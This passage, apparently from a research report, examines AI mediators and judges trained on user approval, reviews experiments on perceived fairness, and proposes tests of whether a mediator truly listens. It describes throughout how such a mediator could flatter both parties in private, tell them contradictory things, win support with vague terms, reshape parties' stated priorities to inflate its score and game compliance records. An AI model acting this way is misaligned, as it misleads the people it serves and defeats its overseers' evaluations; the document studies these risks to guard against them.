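This depends on both parties noticing equally well what they got. Suppose an insurer that knows the going rate raises its rating by 0.8 for each extra point it receives, while a claimant with no basis for comparison raises theirs by only 0.2. Moving 10 points from the claimant to the insurer then lowers the claimant's rating by 2 and raises the insurer's by 8. Training would teach the mediator to favor the insurer and comfort the claimant. Rewarding only the lower of the two ratings wouldn't necessarily help, because the mediator's sympathy could keep the claimant's rating up. In Albuquerque's small-claims mediation, minority women gave the highest ratings of any group despite poor monetary results.

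An AI mediator could also agree more often with the more stubborn party if it behaved like the models that Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied. Those models agreed inappropriately with 34 percent of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14 percent of messages from users who seemed open to it.

Unlike money, flattery is something the mediator can give to both sides. If everyone is in the same room, telling the buyer "You're right to be angry" may please the buyer but annoy the seller. In separate conversations, the mediator can say it to each.

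Suppose private support raises a party's rating by 0.5 points, close to the 0.46 points that it added to rated quality in Cheng and colleagues' live chats. Suppose also that a party who learns that the other side heard the same thing lowers the rating by 0.7. If each party finds out with probability *p*, the average change in a party's rating is

0.5 − 0.7*p*.

On average, flattering both sides gains more than it loses unless *p*, the chance of discovery, is above about 0.71. Parties who no longer speak to each other will seldom compare what they were told often enough to reach that level. The assumed loss of 0.7 from discovery is a guess, but even if the loss were twice as large, flattery would still produce a net gain when *p* was below 0.36.

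The theory of reward models supports the same conclusion. Shapira and colleagues note that raters can favor responses that agree with the user, whichever side of an issue the user takes, so a reward model can learn to reward agreement even from data that covers both sides. Collecting ratings from both the buyer and the seller would not remove that bias if each rated only their own conversation.

Training on users' approval would tend to discourage an AI mediator from flattering the parties about the strength of their cases, because both have to accept the same terms. If the mediator tells the buyer and the seller that each has a very strong case, both will expect to win, and any proposal will disappoint at least one of them. A disappointed party may refuse to settle or give the mediator a low rating.

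It would still leave plenty of flattery that doesn't raise expectations. A mediator can tell each party that they have been patient and generous, and blame the other side for any disappointing terms. Both could then give the mediator the highest rating and leave thinking less of each other. For separated parents, that would be a bad result even if the terms were good.

Human mediators don't seem to get better ratings by keeping the parties apart. In the Maryland courts, longer separate meetings were associated with lower satisfaction on the day of the mediation. This may not hold for AI systems trained on users' approval, because the Maryland mediators had not practiced on thousands of rated sessions, and a party talking to software doesn't have to wait alone while the mediator meets with the other side.

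Putting everyone in one conversation would prevent private flattery, but the parties might then be less willing to reveal what they would accept. A developer could instead keep the conversations separate and compare the transcripts during training. If the mediator told the buyer that the product was clearly defective and told the seller that it clearly wasn't, the developer can penalize the contradiction without knowing which statement is false.

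## AI mediators and AI judges tested with people

Thousands of people have rated AI judges, AI mediators or messages written by AI. Fewer have used an AI mediator in an experiment that also measured something besides their opinion of it, such as how many trades it proposed. Most of these systems were general-purpose language models that followed written instructions and had not been trained on ratings from people in disputes. The experiments can therefore show what raises an AI mediator's ratings and whether high ratings go with better agreements, but not how training a mediator to earn high ratings would change it.

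### A hearing before an AI judge

The fair process effect seems to extend to decisions made by software. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) had 1,710 Americans read about a man who loses a legal decision. Depending on the version, he fails to get a refund for a camera, has to stay in jail until his trial, or receives the maximum sentence for manslaughter. A human or an algorithm made the decision, with or without a hearing, and the researchers described both kinds of judge as highly competent. Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7.

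A second experiment repeated the jail version with 5,086 people. The researchers' regression implies these averages:

| Fairness of the procedure | No hearing | Hearing |
|---|---|---|
| Human judge | 4.59 | 4.95 |
| AI judge | 4.08 | 4.30 |

A hearing raised the AI judge's rating by about 0.23 points, a little under half of the 0.52-point gap between AI and human judges when neither holds a hearing. But human judges also get better ratings when they hold hearings, and the gap is 0.65 points when both do. A court whose human judges already hold hearings therefore can't expect to make an AI judge seem equally fair just by adding one.

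Participants also gave ratings about 0.30 points higher when anyone could trace how each factor had affected the decision. If the effects simply add up, an AI judge that holds a hearing and makes traceable decisions would score about the same as a human judge who does neither.

Each participant read about only one kind of judge and rated how accurate and thorough that judge was, how well the judge understood the man, and whether he had a good opportunity to make his arguments. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia used these ratings from the second experiment to estimate how much each factor contributed to the fairness gap. Lower ratings of the AI's accuracy accounted for about 29 percent of the gap, and lower ratings of its thoroughness for 27 percent. Differences in the ratings of the man's opportunity to speak accounted for only 2 percent. These estimates depend on strong statistical assumptions,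 but they suggest that people mainly worried that the AI would get the decision wrong.

The kind of case affected ratings more than the kind of judge did. In the first experiment, human judges received an average rating of 3.59 in the camera dispute and 4.97 in the manslaughter case, although the researchers varied the procedure in the same ways in both. Perhaps readers thought the man in the camera dispute deserved his refund but the defendant in the manslaughter case did not deserve a lighter sentence. If so, their ratings of the procedure partly reflected what they thought of the outcome.

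The participants read about the hearing rather than taking part in it as litigants, and the researchers told them that it let the algorithm evaluate the man's credibility and emotions. They had no reason to suspect that the listening was fake, so the experiments can't show whether people would notice if it were.

### A human who barely reviews the decision

A court could also have a human judge consult an algorithm and keep the final say. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) tested this in two experiments with 7,651 participants, using sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. Adding the human judge eliminated the fairness gap, even when the judge did very little checking.

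According to NJB's *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*, an announcement of a talk on the research, the human judge's review was either thorough or brief. People did not rate the thorough review clearly higher, which suggests that they were responding mostly to the presence of a human and not to the judge's value as a check on the algorithm's mistakes. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed algorithm seem legitimate.

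Adding a human closed the gap among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals, a difference that an average rating would hide. A separate experiment in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (Demir, Rose and colleagues, 2026) had similar overall results. People rated AI judges as less fair than human ones, but viewed decisions made by a human and an AI together much like human decisions.

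A mediation company could take advantage of this by having a human greet the parties and sign the AI's proposal. Ratings would probably rise even if the human changed nothing in it. Unlike the people in these court cases, the parties could still refuse the terms, but a human signature might make them read the terms less closely.

### Feeling heard by software

In *AI can help people feel heard* (2024), Yin, Jia and Wakslak separated the effect of who wrote a message from the effect of who the recipient thought wrote it. AI-written messages made people feel more heard than human-written ones, but people felt less heard if they believed a message came from AI. The two effects roughly canceled out. According to *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, people who received correctly labeled messages felt equally heard by humans and AI.

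Yin and colleagues then had outside raters examine the messages. The AI was better at sticking to emotional support, while humans made more practical suggestions, which may do less to make someone feel heard. But a mediator's practical suggestions can help the parties find a trade. In the Maryland courts, asking the parties for their own solutions was the most useful approach, and a mediator that only offered sympathy would also not do that.

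*People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* describes another experiment in which AI wrote every message but some were labeled as human. People found the messages labeled as human more empathetic, though less so the more they suspected that AI had edited them. As the title indicates, people also tend to choose a human even though they rate the AI's empathy higher. A mediation program might therefore pick an AI mediator if it compared ratings, but a human if it asked the parties beforehand which they preferred.

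The label effect also gives a company that competes on ratings a reason to be vague about whether the listener is a person or an AI. The company could benefit from AI's more soothing messages without the lower ratings that come with an AI label.

### Opinions before and after court mediation

People may dislike the idea of an AI mediator more than the experience of using one. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) cites a survey of 1,850 people in Germany, which found that respondents were less willing to join a public deliberation if AI helped run it, especially if they were already skeptical of AI. They were reacting to a description and hadn't seen what the AI could produce.

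*Mediating under the Shadow of AI* (2025), presented by a researcher from Hanyang University Law School, reports an online experiment on court mediation with 1,000 participants. An AI chatbot could serve as the mediator, or AI could write the settlement plan. Participants were skeptical at first but much less so after going through the process and reading the plan. They often judged the AI's plans fairer and more accurate than plans written by humans.

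Yet using AI in either role had no significant effect on participants' willingness to accept the plan or their satisfaction with the process. If the AI's plans were better, these two measures did not reflect an improvement that participants often noticed. But the plans may only have seemed better, since participants judged accuracy for themselves.

A general explanation of how the system worked made people more likely to accept a plan when the mediator was a chatbot. When a human had written the plan, an explanation specific to the case made people less likely to accept it, perhaps because it gave them more to disagree with. A mediator trained to get proposals accepted could learn to explain them only in general terms, which would make it harder for parties to spot a bad proposal.

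### Affirmation and firmer positions

Mediators often speak to each party alone before bringing them together. In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, Bergen and Kraus (2026) built an AI system for this stage and compared it with professional mediators. Thirty-eight students spent 8 to 10 minutes preparing for a dispute with two imaginary roommates over chores, quiet hours and guests. After seeing the results, the researchers changed the AI's instructions and tested it on 22 more students.

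| | AI | Human mediators | AI with new instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 20 | 18 | 22 |
| Messages that affirmed the student | 36.6% | 18.9% | 16.8% |
| Change in trust in the mediator (five-point scale) | +0.67 | +0.64 | +0.41 (not significant) |
| Change in importance of the issues (five-point scale) | +0.20 | −0.36 | Not reported |

In the first comparison, trust rose by nearly the same amount in both groups. But the issues became slightly more important to students who had talked to the AI and less important to those who had talked to a human. Bergen and Kraus interpret this as entrenchment in the AI group and flexibility in the human group. Someone who finishes the preparation thinking that chores, noise and guests all matter a great deal has less to offer in a trade.

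With so few students, the difference could be partly due to chance. A rise in importance also isn't always a bad sign, because a student who has spent ten minutes thinking about noise may realize how much it bothers them. The students never negotiated, so there is no evidence that the firmer ones would have reached worse agreements.

The AI also seems to have understood the students' preferences better than the human mediators did. One part of the system predicted them from the conversation with a typical error of 0.61, compared with 0.95 for the mediators. The students' trust in the AI didn't rise noticeably more as a result. The AI affirmed the students too often even though it was good at working out their preferences, so the affirmation wasn't covering for a failure to identify what they wanted.

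The new instructions told the AI to challenge vague answers, ask how a roommate might see things differently, and check whether the student had a backup plan. They also set stricter standards for the part of the system that reviewed each message before the student saw it. This reviewer had rejected only 2.6 percent of messages in the first version, because a single affirming message can look harmless, but it intervened in 22.2 percent in the new version.

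Twenty-two students are too few to establish that trust in the AI rose less when it affirmed them less, and Bergen and Kraus didn't compare the two versions directly. The students' confidence in their own negotiating rose significantly with the new, less affirming version, by 0.73 points. The figure missing from the table matters more, because without it we can't tell whether less affirmation made anyone more flexible.

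The AI's instructions were also to introduce itself as the mediator without mentioning AI, and to answer honestly if a student asked. Some students knew it was an AI, since they complained that the AI was "too positive". But if others didn't know, the label effect suggests that they might have trusted the mediator less if it had said it was an AI.

### Calmer disputes and more trades

In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026), 164 participants took part in a dispute from KODIS, a collection of simulated disputes. A buyer believes that an online seller sent the wrong basketball jersey, the seller refuses a refund, and each has posted a negative review of the other. All participants played the seller, and GPT-4o played the buyer. Each dispute had an AI mediator built on GPT-5, a human mediator with no professional training, or no mediator.

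Before the dispute, each seller divided 100 points among the refund, the two reviews and the apologies, so the researchers could score the result by the seller's own priorities. The average seller put about 39 points on avoiding a refund and 30 on removing the buyer's review. The AI buyer put 57 on getting the refund and 14 on keeping its review up. On those two issues, a full refund in exchange for removing the review is therefore worth 57 + 30 = 87 points to the two sides together, compared with 39 + 14 = 53 if the seller pays no refund and the review stays up.

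| | AI mediator | Human mediator | No mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputes | 55 | 50 | 59 |
| Ended without agreement | 47.3% | 58.0% | 54.2% |
| Share of openings in which the mediator proposed a trade | 0.38 | 0.07 | – |

The mediator had an opening, or a chance to speak, after every message from either side. The AI suggested specific packages, such as a return for a full refund and neutral updates to both reviews. One human mediator only told the parties that they would both have to compromise. The human mediators had the same instructions as the AI and could earn a bonus for helping the parties achieve joint gains.

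The AI was also better at calming people. On a scale from 0 to 1, sellers' negative emotion averaged 0.24 just before the AI's messages and 0.18 just after them. It did not drop significantly with human mediators. These scores came from another language model, whose ratings of anger agreed moderately well with people's (a correlation of .58). Its ratings of sadness and fear, which were also part of the measure, hardly agreed with people's.

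The evidence for better agreements is weaker. The more the two sides' priorities differed, the more joint points the AI gained relative to the human mediators, as one would expect from a mediator that proposes trades. But this pattern was just short of statistical significance (p = .056). It could reflect more agreements in those disputes as well as better ones, because both sides scored zero if they failed to agree.

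A smaller share of negotiations failed with the AI than with the human mediators, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The data are consistent with anything from a failure rate about 30 percentage points lower with the AI to one about 8 points higher.

Still, the same mediator calmed the sellers and proposed far more trades, so a mediator can be soothing and also work on the terms. In the earlier experiment on egalitarian companies, good relationships had accompanied worse deals, perhaps because considerate people kept their priorities to themselves. This AI avoided that problem because the researchers gave every mediator both sides' priorities. The experiment therefore shows that an AI can use priorities it already knows, but a real mediator would first have to get the parties to reveal them.

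Hale and Gratch don't report how satisfied the sellers were, so we can't tell whether a survey would have favored the AI. They note that trained mediators might do better than the crowd workers in their experiment, and that a dispute between two humans might go differently. But newer AI models might well find more trades than GPT-5 did.

### Improving a deal after it is made

An AI intermediary may learn people's priorities more easily after they have reached a deal. In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, Yang and Nyarko tested a procedure that Howard Raiffa proposed in 1985, in which the parties first reach an agreement on their own. A neutral third party then talks to each of them privately and proposes a revised agreement, which takes effect only if both accept it.

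This makes it safer to be frank. A buyer who urgently needs a product has to hide the urgency while they are still negotiating the price, because the seller could otherwise hold out for more. Once they have a price to fall back on, the buyer can mention the deadline and the seller can admit to wanting a quick sale too. In the dispute over the faulty product, an AI could ask the buyer and seller about their priorities after they agreed on the even split. It could then propose a full refund with no apology, which would be worth 20 more points to each.

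Yang and Nyarko had 344 people negotiate in pairs over the sale of a web address. Some pairs kept the agreement they reached. With the other pairs, GPT-4.1 interviewed both sides and proposed new terms, which both sides accepted in 65 of 75 cases. Participants then answered questions on seven-point scales.

| Average rating | Original agreement only | With the AI's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied with the final agreement | 4.90 | 5.64 |
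| Agreement fair to both sides | 4.84 | 5.55 |
| Satisfied with the process | 5.20 | 5.84 |
| Agreement clear and practical to carry out | 6.17 | 6.21 |

Yang and Nyarko infer from the 87 percent acceptance rate that the AI routinely found changes that helped at least one side without hurting the other. Acceptance is better evidence than a rating, since participants were told that a better final agreement could earn them a bonus of up to $3. But it only shows that they expected the new terms to be good for them. The researchers didn't score the agreements, so it isn't known how much value the AI added.

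The changes look sensible. Most of the original agreements covered only price. The AI left the price unchanged in 73 of the 75 proposals and added details such as when the buyer would pay and who would handle the transfer. These details could prevent a later dispute, or they could be harmless additions that people accept from a source that seems helpful. Ratings of how clear and practical the agreement was barely changed, but they were already so high that they had little room to rise.

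The satisfaction ratings are harder to interpret. Only the pairs with the AI had an interview, and Yang and Nyarko acknowledge that some of the increase may come from the extra attention or from hearing that the new offer was a "win-win". The voice experiments were similarly ambiguous, because people gave higher ratings after a chance to speak even when it did not change the outcome.

Yang and Nyarko cite a study of Inspire, earlier software for improving agreements, that measured whether the agreements got better. In that study, 163 pairs had reached an agreement that left joint gains unclaimed. Only 52 of them tried to improve it, and 21 succeeded, or about 13 percent of the 163. The AI's 87 percent is much higher, but it counts acceptances rather than measured improvements, and accepting was a much easier step. The Inspire pairs had to reopen the negotiation themselves, while the AI drafted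 new terms that the parties only had to accept or reject.

Some of the missing evidence may come from a trial that Dinc, Kesten and Ozyurt registered as *An experiment on algorithmic mediation* (2026). They plan to have 480 people bargain for points, half through a mediator that follows fixed rules and half by exchanging offers directly. They will measure total payoffs and perceived fairness. The trial is due to end in March 2027. It won't show how a sympathetic chatbot would affect either measure, because a mediator that only follows rules about offers can't flatter anyone.

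### Choosing statements by predicted approval

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, is the closest thing in these experiments to a mediator trained on approval. It helps small groups find common ground on political questions, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, explain how it works:

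1. Each member of the group writes a short opinion.
2. A language model drafts a number of possible group statements, for example 32.
3. A reward model uses each member's opinion to predict how much that person would agree with each draft.
4. The system turns these predictions into a ranking for each member and combines the rankings as if the members had voted.
5. The group sees the winning draft, or several of the top ones, and writes criticisms. The system uses these to produce a revised statement in the same way.

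The developers trained the reward model on rankings by earlier participants and the drafting model on statements that participants had rated highly. Tests with parts of the system removed showed that the simulated vote contributed most to the high endorsement. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that the system infers people's preferences in this vote instead of asking for them. But members can rank the leading drafts and criticize the winner.

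According to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, the experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, who preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators and rated them as clearer and fairer. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that just over 56 percent preferred them. Tessler and colleagues add that the groups were less divided afterwards. After the machine took account of the criticisms, its statements gave minority views more than proportional weight.

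Training the machine on members' approval of its statements leaves it less room to appear to listen without doing so than training it on a survey about the conversation. It can't earn a high score by expressing sympathy to everyone and then producing the same text whatever they said, because its drafts have to fit what the members wrote.

A statement could win support by being vague. *Agora* (2026) describes a tool for teaching people to find consensus and includes guidelines for scoring a statement's quality separately from its support. According to the guidelines, an ambiguous statement such as "the wage should be fair" may be popular but poor, while a more concrete proposal may be better but get less support.

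Suppose five people discuss the minimum wage. Two rank a specific increase first, a vague statement second and a freeze last. Two have the opposite order, and the fifth ranks the vague statement first. The vague statement beats both the increase and the freeze by three votes to two. It therefore wins under the Schulze method, one of the voting rules the Habermas Machine can use, although four of the five people ranked a specific option first.

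A vague statement may be a reasonable start to a political discussion, but in mediation, an agreement to "resolve the refund fairly" would leave the buyer and seller with the same dispute. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* reviews several critics of the machine and concludes that endorsement isn't enough, and that people also need to be able to trace and contest how the system represented what they said.

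### Simulated disputants

Because experiments with people are slow and real mediations are confidential, some researchers use language models to play both the parties and the mediator. In *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) built a system called AgentMediation to simulate more than 14,000 mediations based on 330 real civil disputes in China. At the end, each simulated party accepts or rejects the solution and rates its satisfaction on a five-point scale. *ProMediate* (2025) also tests AI mediators on simulated parties, but tracks how their attitudes shift and whether they move toward agreement.

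Satisfaction ratings from simulated parties are weak evidence about real people. A simulated party has no money at stake and presumably doesn't care about being heard, so its rating is at best a prediction of what a person would say. The researchers compared the AI's ratings of 50 mediations with those of legal experts using Cohen's kappa, on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.672 for the risk of a lawsuit but only 0.358 for satisfaction. The experts' satisfaction ratings aren't a firm standard for checking the AI's, because the experts agreed with one another no better (0.344) and were also estimating the feelings of simulated parties.

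Some of the simulated results look realistic. When the researchers instructed every party to be accommodating, 97 percent of the mediations succeeded, compared with 82 percent without such instructions, but average satisfaction was slightly lower, at 53.4 out of 100 rather than 54.8. The researchers call this surface-level consensus, in which people agree outwardly but remain dissatisfied. The woman with the damaged belt buckle in Albuquerque may have been a real example. But a language model that has read about accommodating people can imitate this pattern, and we can't learn from the simulation how common it is in real mediations.

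AgentMediation tells us more about the mediator's knowledge of the law, because human experts had already listed the legal provisions relevant to each dispute. The standard AI mediator cited only 30 percent of them, and 36 percent when it could search for relevant law. The simulated parties still accepted its solutions 82 percent of the time. A settlement can be lawful without citing the relevant provisions, and when experts compared 20 simulated mediations with versions written by humans, they nearly always judged the solutions equally lawful. But a real party who never learned of a provision supporting their claim might accept much less than the claim was worth.

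## How to test whether a mediator listens or only appears to

People choosing a dispute service can often find out how fast it is and how much its users liked it, but rarely whether its agreements or decisions were any good.

### What dispute services publish

The American Arbitration Association, a non-profit that administers arbitration and mediation, began offering an AI arbitrator in November 2025. It is available for construction disputes between two parties who both agree to use it and argue only in writing (*AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025). The AI drafts the award, and a human arbitrator revises and issues it.

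The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page advertises cost savings of 35 to 45 percent and decisions 20 to 25 percent sooner. It gives no satisfaction ratings, no figures on whether losing parties paid, and no outside review of the awards. Settlement rates don't apply, because an arbitrator decides the case. The advertised savings are also hard to interpret, because they presumably began as test results or projections. A leaflet from the American Arbitration Association (2025) gave nearly the same figures in October, before the launch, and Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), an article by a law firm, reports that the tool had not issued its first award by March 2026.

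Another law firm's article, KJK's *AAA-ICDR Introduces AI Arbitrator* (2026), lists greater confidence in being heard among the tool's benefits, because parties can correct the AI's summaries of their case. These corrections are a useful safeguard against mistakes, but the parties never see the AI's analysis of the key issues or its draft award, so they can't check whether what they said affected the decision.

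*Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026), the American Arbitration Association's survey of arbitration professionals, reports that regular users of AI trust it more than other professionals do. People who trust AI are also more likely to use it, and a party can learn little about the awards from either fact.

British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online tribunal with human case managers and decision-makers, publishes much more. The figures below come from its *2024/2025 Annual Report* (2025) and, for 2021, from HiiL's *Case study on British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal* (2022).

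| | 2021 | 2022/23 | 2023/24 | 2024/25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felt the tribunal treated them fairly | 91% | 84% | 83% | 80% |
| Felt it handled the dispute in good time | 84% | 67% | 60% | 51% |
| Average days to resolve a dispute | – | 150 | 208 | 277 |

Participants rated timeliness lower as the delays grew, so their answers do reflect things they can observe. They also rated fairness lower, perhaps because people resent waiting.

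Only 487 of about 11,000 people answered the Civil Resolution Tribunal's latest annual survey, and 71 percent of them were applicants. The tribunal's *Participant Survey* (2026) for August had 28 responses. The tribunal counts settled and withdrawn claims as one group, which makes up 54 percent of closed disputes. Many people withdraw because they have reached an agreement, but someone who gave up would be counted the same way. The annual report has no figures on whether anyone paid, and some participants complained that the tribunal doesn't enforce its orders.

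Court mediation programs have similar gaps. Resolution Systems Institute's *Mediation Program Settled Over 25% of All Evictions Filed in Kane County* (2026) covers an Illinois program that mediates mostly over Zoom. Parties reached agreement in 71 percent of 591 mediated cases. Ten percent of the surveys came back; of the tenants who replied, 70 percent gave the mediator the top mark for fairness, but only 48 percent gave the process that mark. One wrote, "There really was no negotiation involved." The summary doesn't report how many tenants kept up their payments or moved out as agreed.

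Governments tend to publish what is easy to count. The Italian Ministry of Justice's *Mediation Report 2025* (2025) compares agreement rates by type of provider for cases that continued past the first meeting. The rates range from 48.5 percent at bar associations to 57.6 percent at chambers of commerce. The *Annual Report and Accounts 2025-26* (2026) of HMCTS, the courts service for England and Wales, reports 75 percent satisfaction with its contact centers.

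Commercial developers favor measures such as the absence of hallucinations and incomplete responses. Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy, in *The Roles AI Is (and Should Be) Playing in Dispute Resolution*, cite a paper titled "We Built Judge.ai. And You Should Buy It", which found neither problem with an AI arbitrator. These measures don't show whether the arbitrator decided the case correctly.

### How well speakers detect inattention

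Participants noticed the tribunal's delays, but it is harder to notice when somebody isn't listening. *Conveying and Detecting Listening During Live Conversation* (Collins, Minson and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies with 1,225 people in which speakers consistently overestimated how closely their partners were listening.

UCLA Anderson Review's *The Listening Gap* describes one study in which 200 people talked in pairs for 25 minutes and privately reported every five minutes whether they were listening and whether they thought their partner was. When listeners reported that their minds had wandered, nearly 80 percent of the speakers thought those listeners were paying attention.

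In another experiment, a screen behind the speaker showed commercials. The researchers told some listeners to pay attention to the speaker, some to watch the commercials, and some to watch the commercials while pretending to listen. Speakers rated their listeners on a six-point scale, giving an average of 5.18 to those who openly watched the commercials and 5.36 and 5.42 to the other two groups. Outside observers who saw one-minute clips correctly identified which instructions the listener had received 37 percent of the time, barely better than the 33 percent expected from guessing.

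The researchers also garbled the sound so that some listeners could make out only a quarter of the conversation. Speakers rated these listeners' engagement at 6.00 out of 7, compared with 6.22 for listeners who heard everything. Speakers did feel less heard by the listeners with the worst sound, so they noticed some difference.

A low rating can be misleading too. In *Mind wandering during conversations affects subjective but not objective outcomes*, Faber, Rees and D'Mello studied 144 people negotiating by computer. How often people thought their partner's mind had wandered correlated at about .94 with how often their own mind wandered, but hardly at all with how often their partner's did.

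*From Conversation to Connection* (Collins, 2024) divides listening into attention, processing and expression. Speakers can observe only expression, and Collins recommends showing attention in words, for example by paraphrasing or asking follow-up questions, because people can nod without listening. This is good advice for people, but a language model can paraphrase a party accurately and then make the proposal it would have made anyway. Testers therefore need to look at the proposal as well as the conversation.

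### Changing one fact

Testers can run an AI mediator twice on the same dispute with one thing changed. In the refund and apology case, the buyer put 70 points on the refund and 30 on the apology, so a full refund without an apology suited both sides. If a tester reverses only the buyer's priorities, the buyer and seller want the same things, and no package is worth more than 100 points to the two of them combined. The original trade would now give the buyer only 30 points, so a mediator that still proposes it hasn't used what the buyer said.

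A language model can give different answers to the same input, so one pair of runs proves little. The tester could run 20 pairs in which the buyer's priorities are reversed and another 20 in which only the product's color changes. If the terms change in 15 of the first 20 pairs and 3 of the second 20, the mediator is probably responding to the buyer's priorities. If they change in 15 of the first 20 and 14 of the second, the mediator's answers are erratic.

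The most direct way to test whether a mediator only appears to listen is to introduce a new fact and see whether the proposal changes. Testers have to decide in advance which facts should matter and how, because a sensible mediator may keep a proposal that still suits both sides. They should compare only the terms of the proposals, since a mediator could mention the new fact sympathetically and change nothing else. A developer who knows the test cases can train an AI mediator to pass them, so some need to stay secret.

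The American Arbitration Association sells a tool called the Resolution Simulator, which gives parties a non-binding decision before they file a case. A construction firm could run a similar test by submitting the same dispute twice, changing only the delivery date, and seeing whether the decision changes.

The human reviewer also needs testing. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* discusses a Canadian decision that set aside an award because of overreliance on AI, and raises the question of how anyone could detect overreliance when there are no glaring errors. One way is to plant errors in practice drafts and count how many the arbitrator catches.

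### Warm wording and better terms

Before using a satisfaction survey to compare mediators, a program should find out how much the answers depend on the agreement. It could ask people to play the buyer in the refund dispute, all with the same priorities, and randomly offer them either the even split or the trade. Half of each group would get the terms in a warm message and half in a plain one of the same length. Suppose these are the average ratings out of 5:

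| | Even split (50 points to the buyer) | Trade (70 points to the buyer) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain wording | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| Warm wording | 4.4 | 4.5 |

Warm wording raises the rating by 1.0 with the split and 0.7 with the trade, or 0.85 on average. Replacing the split with the trade raises it by 0.4 with plain wording and 0.1 with warm wording, or 0.25 on average. If 20 extra points raise the rating by 0.25, warm wording has the same effect as about 68 extra points. A mediator trained on this survey would gain much more from improving its manner than from finding the trade.

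Comparing the rows also shows that buyers barely distinguish the two agreements when the mediator is warm. Training on ratings would tend to make every version of the mediator warm, so the survey would be least informative when the developer relied on it most.

If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1, the experiment needs about 500 people for an 80 percent chance of detecting the average effect of the terms. It needs about 1,400 to detect that warmth reduces this effect by 0.3.

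The program could also tell some buyers about the other agreement before they answer. If the terms then affect ratings more strongly, the buyers cared about the terms but had nothing to compare them with. Parties in real mediations might give more useful ratings if they saw some alternatives first.

The same experiment can compare survey questions. The Scottish Government's *Mediation in civil justice* describes an evaluation of compulsory mediation in Ontario. In Ottawa, 82 percent of litigants were satisfied with the experience, but only 61 percent agreed that it had served justice. In Toronto, the figures were 65 and 39 percent. Answers about justice may depend more on the terms, or litigants may just have a stricter idea of justice. Asking the buyers both questions would help show which explanation is right.

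A company could make its survey look better by comparing the trade with a terrible deal, or by writing a warm message that is barely warm. Testers should therefore base the messages and the gap between the agreements on real sessions.

### Scoring agreements against the best trade

To find out whether a mediator missed a trade, someone has to ask each party privately what matters to them and score the agreement by their answers. In the refund dispute, the even split gets 100 of the 140 available points, or 71 percent.

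Testers should report each party's score as well as the total, because a mediator can raise the total while lowering one party's score. A full refund with half an apology is worth 120 points, but the seller gets only 35 of them, compared with 50 from the even split.

A mediator could also improve its score by changing what the parties say they want. Suppose an agreement gives the buyer a full apology and no refund, and is worth 60 points in total. The mediator then persuades the buyer that the money was never important, and the buyer changes the priorities to 10 points for the refund and 90 for the apology. The same agreement is now worth 120 points, the highest possible total under the new priorities.

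Somebody other than the mediator should record the parties' priorities before the session. People can have good reasons to change their minds during mediation, so it makes sense to ask them again afterwards and calculate a score from each set of answers. A large gap between the two scores would be a reason to read the transcript. Parties may also exaggerate if they think the mediator will see their answers, so the program should keep the answers used for scoring separate from what the mediator sees.

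### Experts who see only the terms

Experts can estimate from the evidence what a claim was worth and check whether the settlement terms are reasonable. They shouldn't see the conversation or the satisfaction ratings, because the observers who watched the clips were easily fooled, and a lawyer reading a transcript in which the mediator sounds warm might be too.

A second reading of the evidence can catch what a tribunal missed. The Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered a property owner to reverse unauthorized alterations, but in 2024 British Columbia's Supreme Court sent the case back, partly because the evidence should have made it clear that a previous owner had made some of them. Losing parties have to apply to the court for such a review, and they filed only 33 applications in 2024/25, when the tribunal made 1,598 final decisions.

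The experts need the original documents. If they rely on the mediator's summary, the mediator can leave out whatever it ignored in its proposal. Somebody should also put the terms into a standard format, so that the experts don't rate a proposal higher because it is elegantly written.

Experts who helped build a system shouldn't be the only ones to judge it. According to the American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR® to Launch AI-Native Arbitrator, Transforming Dispute Resolution*, the developers trained the AI arbitrator on more than 1,500 construction awards and used feedback from construction attorneys and arbitrators. This should make its awards look right to such people, so a separate group would check it better.

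Reviewing every case would be expensive. The tribunal spends an average of 2,109 Canadian dollars on each dispute, and having two experts each review a case for an hour at $300 an hour would add $600. Reviewing a random sample of 100 of the 6,928 disputes it closed in 2024/25 would cost $60,000, or about $9 for each closed dispute. If 5 percent of results were seriously wrong, the sample would almost certainly include at least one.

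Mediation is usually confidential, so the parties would have to agree to the review before mediation starts, and the expert reviewers would have to keep the settlement terms secret. Parties who expect a review may be less frank. The reviewers also can't assume that a settlement below a claim's legal value is a mistake.

### Checking again after several months

When the parties sign an agreement, the program can list each promise and its deadline. It can later check whether they kept their promises and ask again how satisfied they are. This would catch payment plans that seemed reasonable at signing but that the paying party couldn't afford. Garcia Ayala, Wee and colleagues (2026), in *MedAIting with the Mediators*, interviewed a mediator who tries to prevent such plans by asking questions like "Could you actually pay this?"

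A mediator could improve its compliance record by writing vague promises that are hard to break, such as "make reasonable efforts to repair the fence". It could also give up on difficult cases and count only those that settled. The program should therefore record how many promises were specific and report results for every case it took on. Even perfect compliance doesn't show that the terms were good, because people also keep bad agreements.

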